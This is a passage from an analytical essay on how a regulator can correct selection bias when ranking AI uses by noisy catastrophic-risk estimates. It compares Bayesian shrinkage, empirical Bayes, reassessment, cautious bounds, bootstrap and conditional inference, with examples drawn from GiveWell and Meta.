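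Track records have the same weakness. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Fang show that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a product becoming a big hit, can indicate poor forecasting ability, because someone who often makes extreme predictions will occasionally be right. A regulator choosing assessors should therefore check all their past estimates rather than rely on one striking success.

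An extreme estimate can also mean that the use is unusual. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) models experiments in which the prior spread of true effects can differ between experiments, so the amount of shrinkage differs too. If a class occasionally contains a use that is thousands of times safer than the rest, as reading medical scans might be, and the noise is known to be small, a very low risk estimate probably belongs to such a use and needs proportionally less shrinkage.

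The regulator can't tell from the estimate alone whether a use is exceptional or was carelessly assessed. The regulator has to look at the assessment, for example at how many routes to misuse the assessors considered and how hard they tested each one. If they worked carefully and the use has an obvious reason to be safe, the regulator can shrink the estimate less. Otherwise, a risk estimate far below the others in the class is a reason to commission another assessment before allowing the use.

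## Choosing a prior, and corrections that need none

Bayesian shrinkage needs a prior, and nobody has a record of true catastrophic risks that would give the average or spread for a class of AI uses. Some critics conclude that shrinkage only replaces one guess with another. Statisticians have developed other corrections that don't use a prior, though each requires evaluators to provide something else.

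### The objection to priors

Chris Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell (and not the Smith of Smith and Winkler), set out the objection in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). His argument has four steps:

1. A Bayesian correction needs a prior.
2. A well-grounded prior comes from past data on both the estimated and the measured results of similar projects. He accepts that shrinkage may work very well for an organisation with plenty of such data.
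3. For most philanthropic projects, these data don't exist. Researchers have rigorously measured the impact of only a few, and some causes are too new to have any record.
4. The usual substitutes for data don't work, so the correction depends on a prior that nobody can defend.

One substitute is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Smith objects that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". For example, trials might show that a vitamin works at one dose, while a charity hands out three times as much. Assuming that the benefit is equally likely to be more than triple or less than triple adds no knowledge about vitamins.

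The other substitute is intuition. Smith tried to guess the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain on a computer in his lifetime. He started at 1 in 10,000, moved to 1 in 100, and compromised on 1 in 1,000. He calls such figures hazy probabilities and doubts that anyone should calculate with them as if they were the odds of a coin toss.

In a 2011 essay, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued that every rough estimate of a charity's value needs a Bayesian adjustment, but that the adjustment "can rarely be made (reasonably) using an explicit, formal calculation". He favored intuition because he thought his brain drew on many comparison classes at once, and that a prior based only on what he could name and justify might be much less accurate. He also thought that most people who do the formal calculation adjust too little.

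Smith finds this position odd because, in his view, anyone who can draw a prior can do the calculation, however weak the reasons for the prior. If Karnofsky can't do the calculation, his intuition may not be a prior, and his method is closer to ordinary critical thinking. The dispute is partly about terminology, since both men would distrust a spectacular estimate based on weak evidence.

A regulator who uses the raw estimates is still assuming a prior. Using them has the same effect as shrinkage with a weight of one on the estimate, which is right only if the true risks of AI uses can differ without limit. That assumption is less plausible than most guesses at a prior.

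Smith doesn't recommend using raw estimates either. Coverage Critic lists his alternatives, which include comparing several models, surveying experts, and funding projects that produce results quickly enough to test the models. A regulator can do all of this, but it still has to enter a number for each use, because a risk budget is a sum. If it can't defend any number for some class of uses, it should take that class out of the ranking and decide about it another way.

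### GiveWell's discount for deworming

GiveWell applies a rough form of shrinkage without writing down a prior. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) discusses a trial in which giving children deworming drugs raised their adult income by 10 percent. GiveWell multiplies this effect by 0.13, which leaves 1.3 percent, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems too large given the drugs' modest effects on things like years of schooling.

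If the prior has a mean of zero and all the distributions are normal, a weight of 0.13 implies that the noise is about 2.6 times the spread of true effects. GiveWell didn't derive its figure this way and thinks a formal calculation would be very subjective. It takes the trial results for a malaria prevention drug more or less at face value, because it considers that evidence much better. Because the discounts differ between programmes, they can change which one ranks first.

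GiveWell admits that it doesn't know whether the deworming discount makes its model more accurate, because it can't observe the true effect. If the right weight were 0.26, the income benefit would be twice as large. This supports Smith's objection, because the discount strongly affects the estimate and nobody can check it.

Another of GiveWell's examples suggests that some priors are defensible without a record of outcomes. GiveWell had reduced the estimated effectiveness of mosquito nets by 59 percent in Chad but only 14 percent in neighbouring Nigeria, based on very noisy tests of insecticide resistance. It now thinks the difference is mostly noise and may have directed money away from Chad. Mosquitoes in neighbouring countries are probably similar, which is a good reason to move both figures toward a regional average.

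GiveWell prefers to correct a model's inputs rather than its final result, because people have better intuitions about inputs. The same is probably true of AI. A biologist may have a fair idea of how often novices complete a laboratory procedure, but much less idea of the annual probability of a catastrophe. However, GiveWell points out that adjusting inputs can't make up for a factor the model leaves out, such as a route to misuse that assessors have overlooked.

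### One use in two classes

The choice of class can matter more than the estimate. Suppose assessors put the risk of an automated search for software flaws at 10 in a million a year. The regulator could class it with tools for defending software, whose median risk is 1 in a million, or with autonomous hacking systems, whose median is 100 in a million. In both classes, the true risks have a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The estimate is equally far from the two medians on a logarithmic scale, so it gives no reason to prefer either class.

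| Noise (orders of magnitude) | Weight on the estimate | Expected risk as a defensive tool (per million) | Expected risk as a hacking system (per million) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 6.5 | 22 | 3.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.4 | 44 | 10-fold |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 107 | 40-fold |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 144 | 63-fold |

With noise of 1.0 and a risk budget of 10 in a million, the use would take up about a quarter of the budget in one class and more than ten times the budget in the other. Smith's objection therefore holds for poorly understood uses.

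It is much weaker against uses that assessors have studied closely. With noise of 0.3, any estimate below about 3.4 in a million would fit within the budget in either class. With noise of 1.0, the estimate would have to be below about 1 in 14 billion.

The regulator can weight the two classes by how likely it thinks each is, instead of picking one. If it thinks they are equally likely, the expected risk with noise of 1.0 is the average of 2.7 and 107, or 55 in a million. If it gives the hacking class a probability of 10 percent, the expected risk is 13 in a million, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the hacking class. At 1 percent, the expected risk is 3.7 in a million.

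These probabilities are hazy too, but assessors can find evidence about them. They can check whether the tool only reports flaws or also writes working attacks, and who has access to it. The median risk of a class is harder to find out. The prior's shape is also uncertain. Under titotal's power law, for example, no use could have a risk below a fixed minimum.

### Learning the prior from the list

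A regulator with many estimates can use them to learn about the prior. Gelman notes that his 2007 paper and Smith and Winkler's both use hierarchical models, as Senn did, but he doesn't argue for any particular prior. The model's assumption about how classes differ matters less as the list of uses grows.

Empirical Bayes is a simpler version that calculates the prior directly from the list:

1. The average of the estimates serves as the class average.
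2. The variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise. Subtracting the noise variance leaves an estimate of the true variance.
3. The regulator puts both figures into the shrinkage formula.

The second step is unreliable for a short list. Suppose the true spread is 0.5 orders of magnitude and the noise is 1.0, so the correct weight is 0.2. With 20 uses, there is about a 29 percent chance that the estimates will vary less than expected from noise alone. The calculated true variance is then negative, so the regulator sets it to zero and treats all 20 uses as equally risky. The chance of a negative variance is 38 percent with ten uses and still about 7 percent with a hundred. The calculated weight can also be too high. With 20 uses, it is 0.5 or more about 5 percent of the time.

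*Valuing Winners* mentions the same weakness and adds that shrinking toward the overall average can underrate an option that really is far better than the rest. A regulator with a short list would underrate a use like reading medical scans in this way if it put that use in the same class as hacking systems.

The list also can't show how noisy the estimates are. With only one estimate per use, a wide spread could mean that the uses differ greatly or that the assessors made large errors.

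Assessors also cannot detect an error shared by all the estimates from the list alone. If every estimate is too low by a factor of 100, the class average is too low by the same factor, and shrinkage moves the estimates toward the wrong centre. The absence of catastrophes would hardly help assessors detect the error. If they estimated the annual probability of catastrophe at 10 in a million for each of 20 uses, when the true figure was 1,000 in a million, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe would still be about 82 percent.

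### Shrinkage at Meta

Empirical Bayes works much better for organisations that run many experiments and repeat some of them. Meta tests product changes on random groups of users and launches the changes that appear to work, so it tends to launch those with lucky results. The March 2026 version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* describes a correction that uses past experiments to estimate the spread of true effects.

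The method is called "hybrid" because it is a compromise between two kinds of shrinkage. Global shrinkage uses the same prior spread for every experiment. The hybrid method widens the spread when a result is far from zero, so it shrinks extreme results by a smaller proportion, and hardly at all if they are extreme enough.

The researchers tested the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. They compared each corrected estimate with the result of the repeat.

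| Method | Average error (thousandths) | Reduction compared with raw estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 1.280 | none |
| Global shrinkage | 1.121 | 12% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 21% |

The repeats contain noise too, which no correction could predict, so these percentages probably understate the share of avoidable error that the methods removed.

The researchers also simulated what happens if the prior is wrong. Global shrinkage did best when the prior was correct. When a few true effects were much larger than the prior allowed, global shrinkage could do worse than no correction, but the hybrid method still beat the raw estimates.

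Applying the hybrid method to AI uses would be risky. Take the earlier class with a median risk of 100 in a million, a true spread of 0.5 and noise of 1.0. If assessors estimate a use's risk at 0.01 in a million, global shrinkage gives a corrected median of 16 in a million, but the hybrid formula gives only 0.06. Meta can trust extreme results more because it can calculate each experiment's noise from the data. A regulator usually can't calculate the noise in a risk estimate, and an extremely low estimate may come from a careless assessment.

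The researchers also say that Bayesian shrinkage alone isn't enough when a company tests one change many times and analyses only the successful tests. The analysis also has to account for that selection. A developer who submits only the lowest of several risk assessments creates the same problem.

### Assessing the chosen uses again

The simplest correction that needs no prior is to choose uses with one set of estimates and measure their risk with another. Errors in the second set didn't influence the choice, so selection doesn't bias those estimates. Statisticians call this sample splitting when they get the two sets by dividing one dataset.

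Holding back data makes choosing the worse option more likely. *Valuing Winners* gives a formula for how often an experimenter picks the worse of two treatments. With 50 people per treatment and a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the chance is 16 percent if the experimenter uses all the data to choose and 24 percent if they use half. A regulator can avoid this increase by using all the existing evidence to choose and then paying for new assessments of only the chosen uses.

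Cross-fitting is meant to recover some of the lost efficiency. The experimenter uses each half of the data to pick a winner and the other half to estimate that winner's value, then averages the two estimates. But if two teams of AI assessors did this and picked different uses, the average wouldn't describe the risk of either one.

A second assessment helps only if the second team makes different mistakes. In the earlier example where a regulator picks the lowest of 20 risk estimates, the chosen estimate is typically 47 times too low. If half the variance in the first team's errors comes from sources that would mislead any team the same way, such as a route to misuse that nobody has thought of, the second estimate is still about 7 times too low.

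The regulator can also reintroduce selection bias by accident. Suppose it reassesses ten uses that each truly add a risk of 10 in a million, with noise of 1.0. If it keeps only the uses whose new estimate is below 10 in a million, those estimates will typically be about a sixth of the true risk. It can drop the uses that do badly, but it then needs either to make a third estimate for the rest or to apply shrinkage.

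When the regulator adds up fresh estimates whose errors average zero on the logarithmic scale, the total is too high on average, for the same reason that a mean risk exceeds the median. To correct for this, the regulator has to know how noisy the estimates are.

### Ranking by a cautious bound

Another approach is to rank options by a lower bound, a value that each option probably exceeds. Chernozhukov and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard error from each estimate and choose the option with the highest result. They set the multiple so that, with, say, 95 percent confidence, every option's true value is at or above its bound. Because this guarantee covers all the options at once, it still holds for the one that ranks first.

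In the earlier comparison of social programmes, employment support had the highest benefit per dollar, while health insurance for single adults had a slightly lower but much more precise estimate. The multiple is about 2.5 for a choice among eight programmes with independent errors. The bound is −1.4 for employment support and 1.06 for health insurance, so the cautious rule ranks health insurance higher.

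The rule can also divide a budget to reduce uncertainty. For people up to 25, it splits the money between the preschool programme Head Start and a college grant, while the ordinary rule gives everything to Head Start.

Chernozhukov and colleagues tested the rule in simulations based on three real experiments. The table compares the rule with choosing the highest estimate. Losses are percentages of the best policy's value, and the bad case is the loss that 95 percent of the simulations stayed below.

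| Simulation | Average loss, highest estimate | Average loss, cautious bound | Bad case, highest estimate | Bad case, cautious bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccinations | 7.9 | 8.8 | 32.1 | 12.8 |
| Vaccinations per dollar | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Saving money | 15.9 | 28.1 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| Alcohol and self-control | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The cautious rule had smaller losses in the bad case in three of the four simulations, but a smaller average loss in only two. In the saving experiment it was worse on both measures. Chernozhukov and colleagues also say that no multiple is universally right, because the choice depends on how much risk a decision maker will accept.

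For AI risks, the cautious figure is an upper bound. An ordinary 95 percent bound for a single estimate with noise of 1.0 is 44 times the estimate. But the lowest of 20 estimates is typically 47 times too low, so the true risk would exceed that bound about half the time. A bound that covers all 20 uses at once is about 630 times the estimate. With a budget of 10 in a million, the regulator could then allow a use only if its raw estimate was below about 0.016 in a million.

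A cautious bound may penalise a use just because few people have studied it. Suppose reading medical scans belongs to a very safe class of uses with a median risk of 0.1 in a million and a spread of 0.5. Its estimate is also 0.1 in a million, but with noise of 1.5, because nobody thought it worth a detailed assessment. Shrinkage gives an expected risk of 0.18 in a million. The ordinary 95 percent bound is 29 in a million, almost the same as the bound of 31 for a closely studied use with an estimate of 10 and noise of 0.3.

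As noise increases, shrinkage moves an estimate toward the class average, while the bound rises without limit. The bound is therefore unfair to safe uses that are obscure, but it gives developers a reason to have their uses studied. Under shrinkage, the developer of an unusually dangerous use can benefit from keeping its risk poorly understood. In the class with a median risk of 100 in a million, a use estimated at 1,000 in a million has an expected risk of about 650 in a million if the noise is 0.3, but only about 230 in a million if the noise is 1.5.

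GiveWell rejected a similar rule. Noah Haber, a winner of its contest for criticism, had recommended ranking programmes by a low percentile of their estimated cost-effectiveness, such as the 20th. GiveWell replied that its inputs already contain sceptical discounts, so the rule would doubly penalise uncertain programmes such as deworming. This is a good objection to combining the two corrections, but not to using a bound on raw estimates.

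### Calculating the effect of selection

The parametric bootstrap, the second remedy in Gelman's 2007 paper, simulates the selection. In its simplest form, the analyst treats the estimates as the true values, adds fresh noise to them, and picks the best simulated result. The analyst repeats this many times to measure how far the simulated winner's estimate tends to exceed its assumed true value, then subtracts that amount from the actual winner's estimate.

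The bootstrap corrects too little because the estimates vary more than the true values do, and selection bias is smaller when options differ more. In the example where the lowest of 20 risk estimates is typically 47 times too low, the bootstrap estimate of this error would be about 18-fold, so the corrected risk estimate would still be about 2.7 times too low.

Conditional inference takes into account that the winning estimate beat the runner-up. *Valuing Winners* describes a method by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey that finds the true value for which the winning estimate would be typical among estimates high enough to win. The correction is small when the winner is far ahead, because it would have won with almost any error, but can be larger when the two are close, because the winner may have needed a lot of luck.

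The table applies this to the lowest of several risk estimates, with independent noise of 1.0 and equal benefits.

| Second-lowest estimate, compared with the lowest | Correction to the lowest estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 1.07-fold |
| 10 times as high | 2.1-fold |
| 2 times as high | about 120-fold |
| 1.26 times as high | about 7 million-fold |

The last correction is useless in practice, and its confidence interval can be infinitely long when two options are nearly tied. Andrews and his colleagues therefore also propose a hybrid method that keeps the result within a wide interval covering all the options. With 20 uses and the settings in *Valuing Winners*, the hybrid would limit the correction to a few thousandfold, which is still too uncertain for a regulator to act on.

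Conditional inference would help least when estimates are nearly tied, which is also when selection bias is largest, and a list of similar AI uses would often contain near-ties. The method is also designed to give an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low, while a risk budget requires the mean.

### One safety factor for every use

A regulator could multiply every risk estimate by the same safety factor. Every benefit-to-risk ratio then falls by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. A use that ranked first because of an error in its favor still ranks first, but the regulator stops approving uses sooner because each one takes up more of the risk budget.

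The factor has to be much larger than the overrun it is meant to prevent. It works like a smaller budget, which also helps less than it seems to. In the earlier example of a large pool, where the chosen uses had a true total of 7 times the budget, multiplying every estimate by 7 would reduce that total only to about 3.2 times the budget. Reducing it to the budget would take a factor of about 90.

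Choosing a safety factor requires prior information, because the regulator can't calculate the right one without knowing how noisy the estimates are and how widely the true risks vary. If it knows both, it could use shrinkage instead, which would also improve the ranking. A safety factor is more useful against common error, which affects all the uses equally and which shrinkage can't detect.

### Different corrections for different goals

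*Valuing Winners* distinguishes three things a decision maker might want to know. The first is how far the winning estimate is above the chosen option's true value. The second is how far it is above the best option's true value. The third is regret, the amount lost by not choosing the best option. The first always equals the second plus the third.

In Smith and Winkler's example with a gap of one between three options, the corrected figures are 0.54 for the chosen option and 0.22 for the best one, so the regret is 0.32.

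The researchers simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, repeating each version 20,000 times. The method they recommend depends on the goal and on how much the treatments really differ.

| True difference between treatments | To remove bias relative to the chosen treatment | To remove bias relative to the best treatment | To minimise regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Any method |
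| Small or moderate | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| Large | No correction | No correction | No correction |

They also simulated tests like those on a commercial platform, where 82 percent of the variants had no effect. Cross-fitting was again best for removing bias relative to the chosen variant. Shrinkage gave the smallest average squared error, and choosing the highest raw estimate gave the least regret.

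Correcting the estimates doesn't reduce regret in these simulations because the estimates for the treatments are about equally noisy. Correction can reduce regret when ranking AI uses, because some risk estimates are noisier than others and most are probably noisier than the benefit estimates.

A regulator of AI uses wants to choose good uses and stay within the risk budget. It could rank the uses by shrunken estimates, then have the chosen ones reassessed before counting their risks against the budget. Reassessment would also limit the damage from a badly chosen prior, because an error in the prior would affect which uses the regulator picks but not the new estimates of their risk.

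### What evaluators would have to provide

| Method | What the regulator needs from evaluators |
|---|---|
| Shrinkage with a chosen prior | A class for each use, reasons for that class's median and spread, and the noise of each estimate |
| Empirical Bayes | Dozens of comparable uses, all assessed in the same way, and the noise of each estimate |
| Reassessment | A second team with different sources and methods that hasn't seen the first results |
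| Cautious bound | A realistic error range for each estimate |
| Conditional inference | The estimates for refused uses as well as allowed ones, their noise and correlations, and the exact selection rule |
| Uniform safety factor | Evidence about noise and true differences across the whole list |

Nearly every method depends on knowing how noisy the estimates are. Asking assessors how uncertain they are isn't enough, because in the study by Murray and colleagues, the ranges cybersecurity experts gave were a poor guide to who was likely to be wrong.

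A better way to measure noise is to have two independent teams assess the same uses. If neither team's estimates are consistently higher, the noise variance of a single estimate is half the average squared difference between the teams' estimates on the logarithmic scale. With 20 uses, this would give the standard deviation of the noise to within about 16 percent (one standard error), which is accurate enough for shrinkage. But the comparison misses any error that both teams make about the same use, so the measured noise is a lower bound.
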